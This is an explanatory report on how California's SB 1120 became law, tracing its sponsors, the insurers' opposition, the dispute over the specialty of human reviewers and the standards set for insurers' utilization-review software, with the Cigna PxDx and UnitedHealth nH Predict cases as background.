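# How California's SB 1120 on AI in Health Insurance Review Became Law: Sponsors, Opponents and Amendments

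## The bill, its author and the groups behind it

California Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is a 2024 law on the software that health insurers use in judging whether care is medically necessary. It bars insurers from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision. Insurers may still use such a tool as an aid if it meets certain standards, including those on the patient information it uses, discrimination and inspection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect the following January, as the Mountain View Voice reported.

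In Sacramento, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsor is the outside group that proposes it and lobbies for it. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced SB 1120 on February 13, 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024) lists Senator Rubio as coauthor. The sponsor was the California Medical Association (CMA), which represents about 50,000 physicians. Senator Melissa Hurtado did not write the bill, but the roll calls in CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024) show that she voted for it in the Senate Health Committee in April and on the Senate floor in May.

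The law amends two statutes in parallel because California divides the regulation of health insurance between two departments. The Department of Managed Health Care licenses health plans under the Knox-Keene Act of 1975. The Department of Insurance oversees "disability insurers", the Insurance Code's term for a class that includes health insurers.

### How utilization review works

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary. (The statute pairs the term with "utilization management".) It starts when a doctor, hospital or other provider sends the insurer a request. If the request comes before treatment, the review is called prior authorization. Insurers also review care that is under way or finished.

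The insurer then compares the request with its clinical criteria. Practicing providers must help develop these criteria, and the insurer must re-evaluate them at least once a year and show them to any member of the public who asks. A health plan must also have a medical director with an unrestricted California license who is responsible for the process. According to an Assembly Health Committee staff analysis reproduced by CalMatters, insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps hold down premiums. The staff also wrote that it can delay treatment and that patients sometimes give up on care after an improper denial.

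A health plan then has at most five business days to approve, modify, delay or deny an ordinary request made before or during care, a limit that already appeared in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011). The limit is 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat, such as the loss of life or limb. The period starts when the insurer has the information it reasonably needs. An insurer still waiting for a record, an expert's opinion or a further test can take longer, but it must tell the provider and the patient in writing what it is waiting for and when to expect a decision.

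The insurer must tell the provider within 24 hours of the decision. If it denies, delays or modifies care, it must ordinarily also notify the patient in writing within two business days, under the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01* (2024). The notice has to explain the reasons, the criteria and the clinical grounds. The provider's copy must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which presupposes that a professional is responsible for the decision. A patient who disagrees can appeal to the insurer and also seek independent medical review, the state's external appeal, in which outside clinicians decide whether the care was medically necessary for that patient.

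### The rule already in force

California law had long allowed only licensed physicians, or licensed professionals competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify an authorization request for reasons of medical necessity. SB 1120 can therefore look redundant at first, since software has no license.

But the old rule covers only individuals, and a computer program is not an "individual." The rule stops a clerk from refusing a scan, but it doesn't set out what a physician must do before refusing one or how far the physician may rely on a computer's answer. A physician who signs a batch of refusals that software has prepared can claim to have met the requirement.

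The size of this gap is debatable. State regulations separately require insurers to carry out a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that reviews lasting only seconds were hard to reconcile with California law. If he was right, the state already had grounds to investigate but lacked a rule specifically about software.

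### The reports and lawsuits that prompted the bill

Becker's office gave the Senate Health Committee a set of articles about insurers' use of AI. In the summary of one article by Teri Boughton, the committee's consultant, physicians "rubber stamped" a computer's decisions and allegedly had to meet certain metrics. Boughton did not name the insurer, but the description best fits the investigation of Cigna that ProPublica published with The Capitol Forum in March 2023.

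That investigation concerned a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system flags it for refusal, and a company doctor signs off on the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard of the cases they had cleared, which would explain the reference to "metrics".

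One of the patients, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and refused again on appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews could not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. That is true, but a denied claim still leaves the patient with the bill. PxDx is a simple matching exercise, far from what most people now mean by AI, and in its answer to a later lawsuit Cigna (2025) denied that it is even an "algorithm". That defense would be weaker under SB 1120, which includes the words "or other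 software tool".

Boughton's summary of another article described a class action against a company accused of failing to have a doctor determine coverage in a "thorough, fair, and objective manner". *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, a summary of a suit over a program called nH Predict, uses the same phrase. The two summaries may describe the same suit, but the phrase also echoes California's own regulation, so the shared wording doesn't prove it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) discusses the nH Predict suit by name.

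nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT had investigated the program in 2023, in work that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. They opened with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, a company called Security Health Plan, stopped paying. STAT also found that naviHealth pressed its staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, as Public Citizen recounts. A target like that could be the "metrics" in Boughton's summary too, which is one reason to treat the Cigna identification as probable and no more.

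The families of two deceased patients sued in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. In their *Complaint* (2023), they alleged that UnitedHealth let AI wholly determine patients' coverage needs and that patients who appealed nH Predict denials won more than 90% of the time. Healthcare Dive reported that figure alongside an analysis by the health research group KFF, which found that members appealed only 0.2% of denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a 90% success rate among the few who do is not the error rate for all denials. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum maintains that nH Predict only guides care planning and plays no part in coverage decisions, according to the trade outlet Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

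The patients in the Minnesota case had Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Federal rules govern most of what those plans do, so a California statute could do little about the conduct the families allege. Becker saw the lawsuits as evidence of a wider pattern. He told the Assembly Health Committee in June that companies were accused of using AI to wrongfully deny essential care to "hundreds and thousands of patients", the Mountain View Voice reported. Humana, another large insurer, faced a similar suit in Kentucky over the same program.

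Neither the Cigna case nor the UnitedHealth case had reached trial by late August 2026. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the suit over PxDx in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived, but only for three of the six named plaintiffs, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). One of those three has since left the suit under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) describes an agreement to share depositions with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut.

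In Minnesota, Judge John Tunheim allowed some of the claims against UnitedHealth to proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for class certification. The families count overpaid premiums among their losses. In August 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defense, under which courts decline to second-guess prices that a company has filed with its regulator. The Legislature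 therefore acted on allegations and good reporting, before any court had found that either program broke the law.

### The sponsor's case

In its letter to the Senate Health Committee, CMA credited AI with improving access to care and helping providers. But it objected that an AI tool can rely on faulty, outdated or biased data and lead to the wrong treatment for a patient. CMA wanted a provider to have final approval whenever an insurer used AI in utilization review, as well as safeguards against discrimination. It warned that without the bill, AI could deny patients essential care.

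Dr. Anna Yap, a Sacramento emergency physician, testified for the association on April 10, 2024. She said that the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the AI models physicians use to detect cancer or choose a treatment, but that the tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for that treatment "have little independent oversight". The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) quotes this testimony and includes a related point from Becker, that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's medical history and needs.

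The asymmetry Yap described is real, but SB 1120 closes only part of it. The law opens an insurer's tool to inspection, but the insurer needs no agency's approval before using it. Her contrast also understates the risks of clinical AI. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included two tools for clinicians among their examples of medical software going wrong. One was a model, trained on 15,000 pneumonia patients, that recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Asthmatics in the data had died less often, but only because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive treatment. The other helped doctors judge whether a patient could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean. It underestimated the chances of Black and Latino patients, so doctors performed more cesareans on them.

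CMA also had a professional stake in the bill, since its members submit the requests that insurers refuse. The insurers' trade associations responded that health professionals already monitor these tools, and they objected mainly to a clause on reviewers' specialties.

### The coalition

The Senate Health Committee's April analysis listed eight organizations in support, including CMA. There were 14 by May 1 and 21 on the Senate's final list of August 28, all of which CalMatters reproduces. All of the final 21 except the California Academy of Family Physicians were already on the Assembly Health Committee's list in June.

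| Type of group | April | Added by May 1 | Added by August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | CMA; California Chapter of American College of Cardiology; California Orthopedic Association; Psychiatric Physicians Alliance of California | California Rheumatology Alliance | California Academy of Family Physicians; Physician Association of California; San Francisco Marin Medical Society |
| Dentists and podiatrists | – | – | California Dental Association; California Podiatric Medical Association |
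| Hospitals and health systems | California Hospital Association; Providence Medical Group and Clinical Network | – | Providence |
| Clinics | – | – | CPCA Advocacy (California Primary Care Association) |
| Patient groups | – | Breathe California; Spondylitis Association of America | – |
| Autism services | – | Autism Business Association | – |
| Labor | – | SEIU California | – |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | – | Consumer Attorneys of California | – |
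| Life sciences industry | California Life Sciences | – | – |
| Privacy advocates | Oakland Privacy | – | – |

Fourteen of the 21 supporters are clinicians, hospitals or clinics, or represent them, so they are on the side that requests approval in utilization review. The dentists' association first appeared on the lists in June, the month Becker extended the bill to dental plans. The motives of the rest are partly guesswork, because the committee analyses give reasons from only two of the 21, CMA and Oakland Privacy. Lawyers who sue insurers would have an obvious reason to favor the bill, as would companies whose drugs and devices insurers may decline to cover. Another group, the California Academy of Preventive Medicine, offered support on the condition that insurers not use AI criteria in prior authorization without approval from their medical or clinical director.

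Oakland Privacy, which had no patients or claims at stake, focused on the design of the software. It wrote that people choose the criteria for an automated system, and that they can enter data wrongly or give a factor the wrong weight. Updates to the algorithm can also lag behind medical research. CMA had made similar complaints about outdated and biased data, but Oakland Privacy added that medicine is still struggling against its own bias, and that "institutionalizing it permanently in machine learning" would set that effort back. A mistaken weight in an insurer's software affects every request that passes through it until somebody notices, whereas a biased or outdated human reviewer affects only the cases they handle.

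## Who may deny care: the dispute over human reviewers

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lists seven rounds of amendments between April and August 2024, each of which changed the rules on human decision-makers at least slightly. Insurers fought over one phrase about the reviewer's medical specialty, which stayed in the bill from April to June. The explicit ban on denial by software did not appear until August 23, a week before the final floor votes.

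### The supervision clause

The bill Becker introduced in February would have given insurers a single duty, to "ensure that a licensed physician supervises the use of artificial intelligence decisionmaking tools" whenever those tools informed a decision to approve, modify or deny a request. The clause expressly covered approvals, unlike any of the rules that replaced it. But it applied only to requests made before or during care, so it wouldn't have covered Cigna's PxDx system, which handled claims after treatment. The original bill gave the human role only to physicians, but every later version, despite the act's title, let other qualified professionals make the decision too.

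Three trade associations wrote to the Senate Health Committee about the clause: the national group America's Health Insurance Plans, the California Association of Health Plans, and the Association of California Life and Health Insurance Companies. They complained that the bill did not define "supervise", which might confuse regulators and others in health care. They suggested "monitor" instead, to match other provisions of the law on utilization management tools. They did not oppose the bill at this stage. They described it as an attempt to start a dialogue and offered to keep talking, according to the committee analysis on CalMatters.

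They had a point about the missing definition. A physician could "supervise" a tool by checking each of its results, or by approving it once and glancing at a report every few months. But "monitor" would have been no clearer, and it suggests watching how a tool performs without the responsibility a supervisor normally has for what it does.

Neither word stayed in the bill. Becker's amendments of April 1 introduced a much longer set of rules and should have removed the supervision clause, but the old paragraph was left in by mistake. Boughton, the committee's consultant, pointed this out in her analysis, and Becker agreed to delete the paragraph, which was gone from the April 15 text. The associations liked the replacement for "supervises" even less.

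### The same-specialty requirement

Under the April 1 text, only a licensed physician or other provider who was competent to evaluate the clinical issues could deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The competence requirement mostly repeated existing law, although the old rule covers only denials and modifications, not delays. The text added a new requirement that the reviewer have "the same or similar specialty as the requesting provider".

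It was unclear which denials the clause covered. It appeared in a new subdivision on software, but its wording was not limited to decisions that involved software, so read literally it covered every denial an insurer made. The associations may have read it that way, since they warned that it would "substantially limit who is allowed to conduct utilization reviews". Staff of the Assembly Health Committee later treated it as a rule for reviews that used AI.

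By May 1 the three associations had taken a position of "oppose unless amended", meaning that they would drop their opposition if the Legislature made a named change. The July 2 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their letter at length. The associations wrote that health plans had used automated tools for years to work more efficiently, inform decisions and cut administrative work. They said that plans did not use the tools in isolation and that appropriate health professionals monitored them. They appreciated that much of the bill resembled current federal guidelines, but objected to "narrow clinical peer review language" that they said went well beyond existing law. In their view, the law already required a competent professional to carry out reviews on time, and a treating provider who disagreed with the result could turn to independent medical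 review. They considered the specialty requirement unnecessary and expected it only to add costs.

The letter left out some arguments for this position. Patients who take a dispute to independent medical review already get a specialist, because the physician reviewer must be board-certified in an area appropriate to the condition or treatment. SB 1120 instead matched the reviewer to the requesting provider, whose specialty is a poor guide to the expertise needed. If a family doctor ordered a genetic test, the clause would have sent the refusal to another family doctor and might have excluded a geneticist. The American Medical Association had recently adopted a policy on insurers' use of AI that also called for reviewers with expertise in the service under review. Insurers would also have needed reviewers from many specialties on call to meet the 72-hour limit on urgent requests.

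Other parts of the associations' case were weaker. Plans may never have used the tools in isolation, but PxDx wasn't used in isolation either, since doctors signed off on its denials in batches. Independent medical review helps only the patients who pursue it, and Cigna had expected few to appeal PxDx denials. The letter, as committee staff quoted it, gave no figure for the added cost.

CMA, the bill's sponsor, does not seem to have defended the specialty requirement strongly. In the passages that staff quoted, it argued for a provider's final approval but never mentioned specialty. The requirement also would not have done much about the abuse that prompted the bill, because it governed who signed a refusal, and a specialist can sign a batch of refusals without reading them as quickly as any other reviewer.

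### Newsom's veto of an earlier bill

In 2022 the Legislature passed an earlier bill with the same idea, AB 1880 by Assemblymember Joaquin Arambula, but it did not become law. The bill would have required a "clinical peer" to review a provider's appeal when an insurer refused to cover a prescription drug. This included refusals to grant an exception to step therapy, the practice of making a patient try one drug before the insurer will pay for another. AB 1880 defined a clinical peer as a licensed professional who practiced in the same or a similar specialty as the condition or treatment under review.

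Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1880. He wrote that insurers should make every effort to streamline their reviews and reduce barriers to necessary care. But he found the bill's requirements "duplicative of California's existing Independent Medical Review requirements" and noted that the bill applied only to prescription drugs. He encouraged legislators to build on existing procedures instead.

The insurers' associations made much the same argument against SB 1120 two years later, but it applies less well to that bill. AB 1880 would have added a specialist at the appeal stage, alongside an external review that already supplies one. Under SB 1120, the specialist would have made the original refusal, and a better first decision could spare a patient the appeal. But SB 1120 covered every kind of care, so its specialty requirement would have burdened insurers far more than AB 1880's.

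Staff of both health committees described the veto in their analyses of SB 1120, so Becker and CMA had good reason to expect Newsom to object if the requirement reached his desk. But neither committee gave the veto as a reason for removing the requirement.

### Why the Assembly removed it

The Assembly Health Committee took up SB 1120 on June 18. Under the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2024), the committee could limit testimony to two witnesses a side, with two minutes each. The committee's consultant, Kristene Mapile, had recommended deleting the specialty requirement "to address concerns" that it made the rules for reviews with AI inconsistent with those for reviews without AI. The committee agreed, and the June 20 text omitted the requirement.

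Mapile's analysis did not explain the problem, but an example can illustrate it. Suppose two insurers receive the same request for a knee operation. One uses software to check it against clinical criteria, and the other uses a nurse. To deny the request, the first would need a reviewer in the surgeon's own field or a similar one, while the second would need only a competent professional. The patients would have different protections because their insurers check requests differently. An insurer could also avoid the stricter rule by turning the software off, an incentive that would have fit poorly with Becker's stated aim of adding safeguards "without discouraging companies from using this new technology".

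The risks specific to software are a fair argument for setting standards on the software, or for making reviewers look harder at its results. They are a much weaker argument for requiring a specialty match, which would be equally useful, or equally burdensome, when no software is involved. The Legislature could have removed this inconsistency by extending the requirement to all reviews, but that would have been a larger version of the idea Newsom had already rejected.

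### The ban on denial by software

The July 8 text lacked the specialty phrase but still required a human decision. Only "a licensed physician or other health care provider" competent in the clinical issues could deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person had to consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

The August 22 amendments tightened this rule slightly. They replaced "other health care provider" with "a licensed health care professional". They also extended the rule to decisions based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity, which made it harder for an insurer to avoid the rule by citing another ground for refusal. Finally, they required the professional to decide by "reviewing and considering" the patient's information, where the July text had said only "considering".

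The wording that is now law came a day later. Under it, the tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based wholly or partly on medical necessity. A "determination of medical necessity shall be made only by" a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues.

The August 23 text changes little for outright denials, because the bill as it stood in July already required a clinician to make every denial, which ruled out denials by software. The new text does make violations easier to identify. If a program issues denials automatically, a regulator can cite a flat prohibition, and the word "only" leaves little room for an insurer to claim that software and a clinician decided together.

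The harder case is a system like PxDx, where the insurer can say that the doctor who signed the refusal made the decision. The phrase "reviewing and considering" offers the best reply, since a doctor who never opens a patient's file has not reviewed the patient's history. So the little-noticed change of August 22 may do more to prevent rubber-stamping than the ban itself. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and it requires the reviewer to look at the clinical history only "as applicable", so an insurer could argue that no history applies to a routine blood test.

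The meaning of "delay" is also uncertain. Many systems could approve simple requests at once and queue the rest for a human. Queued requests take longer, and the software queues them for reasons connected with medical necessity, so a strict reading might count this as a delay by the tool. The more sensible reading is that a request still within the legal deadlines has not been delayed, because otherwise the law would discourage insurers from sending doubtful cases to a person.

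### Does the ban reach approvals?

The sentence that prohibits the tool from denying, delaying or modifying care does not mention approvals. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, and an approval can also be such a determination. The same statute elsewhere refers to insurers that approve requests "based in whole or in part on medical necessity". Read literally, the statute therefore also prohibits software from approving care on that basis. Insurers would need a clinician to review every easy case, and patients would wait longer for undisputed care.

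Several things count against that reading. The sentence about determinations refers back to the older rule on who may decide, which restricts only denials and modifications. Another provision covers approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring them to have a license, and it would be strange if a clerk could approve a scan but a computer could not. The law also requires the tool to base "its determination" on the patient's own information, which implies that the tool may make some determinations. Assembly staff summarized the August 23 text as prohibiting denials, delays and modifications by software and requiring a professional to make "such determinations", where "such" refers to those unfavorable decisions.

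In *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, the DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) wrote that the law stops AI tools from making medical necessity determinations, although insurers may still use them in the review process. They found it more explicit on this point than the federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, which says that such tools may assist with coverage decisions if they follow the applicable rules. They did not make an exception for approvals. The narrower reading, that the law bars AI only from denying care, still seems better because it makes sense of the statute as a whole, though one more sentence in the August amendments would have settled the matter.

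The August 23 change also came close to meeting a request from the California Academy of Preventive Medicine, which had offered conditional support. By June the academy was asking Becker to clarify that a licensed physician or licensed health care professional must make final decisions involving denials, and the final text does so. The law does not include the academy's original condition, that an insurer's medical or clinical director approve any AI criteria used in prior authorization. The director has only a general duty to ensure that the review process complies.

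### One refusal under three texts

Suppose a cardiologist asks an insurer to cover an MRI of a patient's heart. The insurer's software finds that the request doesn't meet its criteria and passes it to a radiologist who has read heart scans for 20 years. The radiologist reaches the same conclusion and denies the request.

| Text | Words that matter most | May the radiologist refuse? |
|---|---|---|
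| April | "same or similar specialty as the requesting provider" | Probably not. The insurer needs a cardiologist or someone in a similar field. |
| July 8 | "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" | Yes, after considering the cardiologist's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. |
| August 23 (final) | "reviewing and considering" | Yes, but the radiologist must review that information as well. The software's result can't serve as the refusal. |

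The April answer is only probable because the bill never defined a "similar" specialty. The patient lost a protection when the Assembly deleted the phrase, but it is hard to say how much it would have helped, since a cardiologist may better understand how the scan would change the treatment while the radiologist may better understand what it can show. Under all three texts, the patient could go on to independent medical review.

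If the radiologist signed the refusal without reading the file, the insurer would probably have violated every version of the bill, because even the April text required the reviewer to consider the cardiologist's recommendation. The refusal would be hardest to defend under the final text.

### Did the insurers withdraw their opposition?

Legislative staff recorded the associations' position inconsistently. In April, Boughton put their letter under "concerns" and correctly reported no opposition at that point. In May she listed all three as opponents. Mapile's June analysis summarized their oppose-unless-amended letter but listed opposition as "None on file". The July 2 analysis by Josh Tosney of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter and, one page later, also listed opposition as "None on file". Each register may have counted only outright opposition,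 or only letters filed with that committee. The registers were certainly patchy, since Tosney listed 10 supporters two weeks after Mapile had listed 21.

Tosney wrote in his synopsis that the associations opposed the bill unless Becker removed the requirement that a physician or other provider have "final approval of any utilization review decisions involving an AI". That would be a far more radical demand than the one in their letter. The phrase closely follows CMA's description of the bill, so Tosney may have borrowed the sponsor's summary.

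He had some excuse. The associations asked for the removal of the language in paragraph (k)(3), which, taken literally, would have deleted the whole rule on human decision-makers along with the specialty phrase. But their argument was entirely about specialty. They also said the new clause was unnecessary because a competent professional was already required, which suggests they did not object to professionals making the decision. In any case, the letter was out of date by July 2, because the specialty phrase had been removed from the bill 12 days earlier.

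Later analyses do not mention the associations. The Assembly's later floor analyses mention only the Department of Finance, which opposed the bill because of its cost. Boughton's last analysis, dated August 30, reports no opposition as of August 28. It also omits the Department of Finance, so it is weak evidence that the insurers had changed their minds.

The bill's record on CalMatters contains no letter of withdrawal. The site's table of positions still lists the two California associations as "against unless" amended, with dates of June 18 and 19, just before the specialty phrase was removed. It lists America's Health Insurance Plans as simply "against", with no date. Most likely, the opposition lapsed once the Assembly had made the change the associations wanted, as an oppose-unless-amended position implies. Their silence in late August fits this. If they had objected to clinicians having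 the final say, the ban of August 23 would have given them a new reason to fight, although it left them only a week to do so. None of the three groups appears on any list of the bill's supporters.

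## What the software must do: how the standards were rewritten

SB 1120 bars software from making the decision to refuse, delay or change care, but most of its text on software sets standards for how a tool must work while it assists a reviewer. Becker added a list of these standards on April 1, and by late August the Legislature had changed every item except the rule that a tool may not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking".

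### The federal documents behind the list

In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, published answers to common questions about its new rules for Medicare Advantage, including one about algorithms. According to Boughton's May analysis on CalMatters, CMS allowed plans to use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions but held them responsible for making sure it followed the ordinary coverage rules, which require a decision about the individual patient. An algorithm that relied on "a larger data set" instead of the patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes would break those rules. CMS also said that AI could not change coverage criteria over time or apply criteria that the plan had not made public, and that plans should check a tool for bias before using it.

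Boughton also described a "playbook" from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS. It has six principles for trustworthy AI:

- fair and impartial application
- transparent and explainable data use
- responsible and accountable governance
- robust and reliable outputs
- safety and security from risks
- respect for privacy, with no use of data beyond its intended and stated use

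The April list looks like a combination of the CMS answer and the playbook. Its first item, on the patient's own history and circumstances, follows the CMS answer. Most of the rest follows the playbook, in places almost word for word: the bill required tools to be "fairly and equitably applied" and "protected from risk", and it barred the use of data beyond its "intended and stated purpose". The discrimination item may come partly from CMS, which reminded plans of federal civil rights law, but the bill named many more protected grounds than CMS did.

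These matches are inferred from the wording, since Boughton did not link either document to particular items. CMA wrote that the bill "adopts federal guidance" on health plans' AI, and the insurers' associations thought much of it mirrored federal guidelines, but neither named a document. CMA's description fits only the CMS answer, because HHS wrote the playbook's principles for its own agencies. If the playbook match is right, Becker turned HHS's advice to its own agencies into binding rules for private companies, with criminal liability for health plans that willfully break them. That would explain why several items were so vague in April.

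The bill never included some of the federal material. No version required an insurer to be able to explain a tool's result, even though Tosney warned in a July analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection about "black boxes" whose predictions nobody can clearly explain. The bill also did not require a check for bias before a tool goes into use.

### The standards in April and in the final law

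The table compares the April 15 text in LegiScan's *Bill Text: CA SB1120* (2024) with the final one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024).

| Standard | April 15 | Final law | Changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient information | Medical history and individual circumstances | Adds other relevant information in the patient's record, but only "as applicable" | June 10, July 8, August 22 | Mixed |
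| Group data | – | No reliance "solely on a group dataset" | August 22 | Slightly stronger |
| Clinical criteria | – | The tool's criteria must meet existing law | August 22 | Stronger |
| Discrimination | None on 16 listed grounds | None "in violation of state or federal law" | June 10, July 8, August 22 | Narrower |
| Fairness | "fairly and equitably applied" | Adds compliance with applicable HHS rules and guidance | August 22 | Clearer |
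| Inspection | "open to inspection" | Open to audits and compliance reviews by state regulators | August 22 | Narrower |
| Disclosure | Tool "disclosed in the written policies" | Policies must disclose its "use and oversight" | July 8 | Clearer |
| Review | Policies "with accountability for outcomes" | Periodic review of performance, use and outcomes | June 10, July 8 | Mixed |
| Patient data | No use beyond its stated purpose | Same, consistent with named privacy laws | July 8, August 22 | Clearer |
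| Harm | "protected from risk that may" cause harm | Must not cause harm | June 20 | Mixed |

The July 8 text came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, where Becker agreed to what Tosney called "clarifying changes". The most useful one made insurers responsible for compliance. The earlier text said that algorithms "shall comply" with the standards, but software can't have legal duties. The July text requires the insurer to "ensure" that its tool meets the standards.

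### Patient information and group data

The April text referred to the patient's circumstances "as presented by the requesting provider". An insurer could have blamed an incomplete request for a bad result, even if the missing test was in its own files. Becker reduced that problem on June 10 by adding a reference to other relevant clinical information in the patient's record.

The July 8 amendments then weakened the standard, probably by accident. In the June version, the words "as applicable" followed "medical history or dental history" and meant only that a dental plan should look at dental history. The committee moved them to the start of the list, where they qualify all the information a tool must use. An insurer can now argue that some of that information doesn't apply to a particular request.

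The August 22 ban on relying "solely on a group dataset" partly fixes this, because an insurer can't claim that no patient information applied and then decide from statistics alone. The ban also addresses a complaint to CMS in June from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress, who said these tools "apply a generalized need for care" to individual patients. But the word "solely" makes the ban easy to satisfy. A program that takes a patient's age and diagnosis and predicts everything else from thousands of other patients does not rely solely on group data. The ban also would not clearly cover a system like PxDx, because PxDx's list of accepted tests is a set of rules and the law does not define "group dataset".

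Another August 22 addition, which may prove more important, requires the tool's "criteria and guidelines" to comply with existing law on clinical criteria, including the public's right to see them. That is an obstacle for a machine-learning model with no criteria that can be written down. The addition also restores part of the CMS position against AI that changes coverage criteria or applies unpublished ones.

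### Discrimination

The April text barred direct or indirect discrimination on grounds including race, religion, "expected length of life", "degree of medical dependency", "quality of life" and "other health conditions". The last ground was unworkable if read literally, because a check on medical necessity has to treat patients differently based on their health conditions. For example, a tool might recommend insulin only for people with diabetes.

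The July 8 text barred the use of a tool only if the tool "adversely" discriminated. That might have protected a program that offered extra screening to older patients, but it didn't solve the insulin problem, because a refusal is adverse to the person refused. On August 22 the Legislature removed the word "adversely" and the list, and the law now forbids only discrimination that violates state or federal law. In a summary for the Senate, Boughton described the new clause as having "less specificity".

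The final text also covers less. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a year to live, and the insurer's reviewer relies on that prediction to refuse an expensive drug. The April text would have addressed this directly. Under the final text, the patient would need another law that covers it, perhaps one on age or disability. The Legislature could have deleted "other health conditions" and kept length and quality of life, but it would then have had to specify when a doctor may properly consider them.

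The final clause still adds to regulators' powers. They can impose administrative penalties for any breach of the utilization review statute, so they can now act against a discriminatory tool under that statute as well as under civil rights law.

### Inspection, disclosure and review

The April text's phrase "open to inspection" did not specify who could inspect the software. Read broadly, it would have let a patient, doctor or researcher demand to see it. The final text limits inspection to audits and compliance reviews by the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people with low incomes. The parallel section of the Insurance Code assigns inspection to the Department of Insurance.

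Insurers had reason to want this change, since public inspection could expose a vendor's trade secrets. But it leaves patients in California in much the same position as the members of Congress who complained in their letter to CMS that they could not judge a tool's accuracy without knowing its inputs. Existing law lets the public request an insurer's written policies, which must describe the tool's "use and oversight." Health plans must also submit those policies to the Department of Managed Health Care for approval, although the department does not approve the software itself.

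The April text required a tool to be "governed by policies with accountability for outcomes" and required insurers to review and revise those policies for accuracy and reliability. On June 10, Becker extended the accountability to performance and use. The July 8 text instead required periodic review of the tool's actual results "to maximize accuracy and reliability". Results are a better target for review than policies, but the new text removed the word "accountability".

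SB 1120 also sets no interval for testing the software. Existing law requires insurers to evaluate their clinical criteria every year, but they could presumably test the software less often. The bill doesn't specify what a tool must be accurate about either. A program trained on an insurer's past decisions could score well by reproducing them, including the mistakes. Comparing its results with those of independent medical review would be a harder test, at least for disputes that reach such review.

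### Patient data and harm

The data standard changed least in substance. The July 8 amendments limited it to patient data and tied it to California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. On August 22 the Legislature added "as applicable" after the names of those laws. The bill never required approval from the data's owner or steward, as the playbook's principle did. The standard leaves open whether an insurer may train its next model on records it collected to judge claims.

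The harm standard changed more than the Assembly Health Committee acknowledged. The April text required a tool to be "protected from risk that may directly or indirectly cause harm". Mapile recommended what she called a "technical amendment", replacing "protected from risk that may" with "not". The June 20 text adopted it, requiring that a tool not directly or indirectly cause harm.

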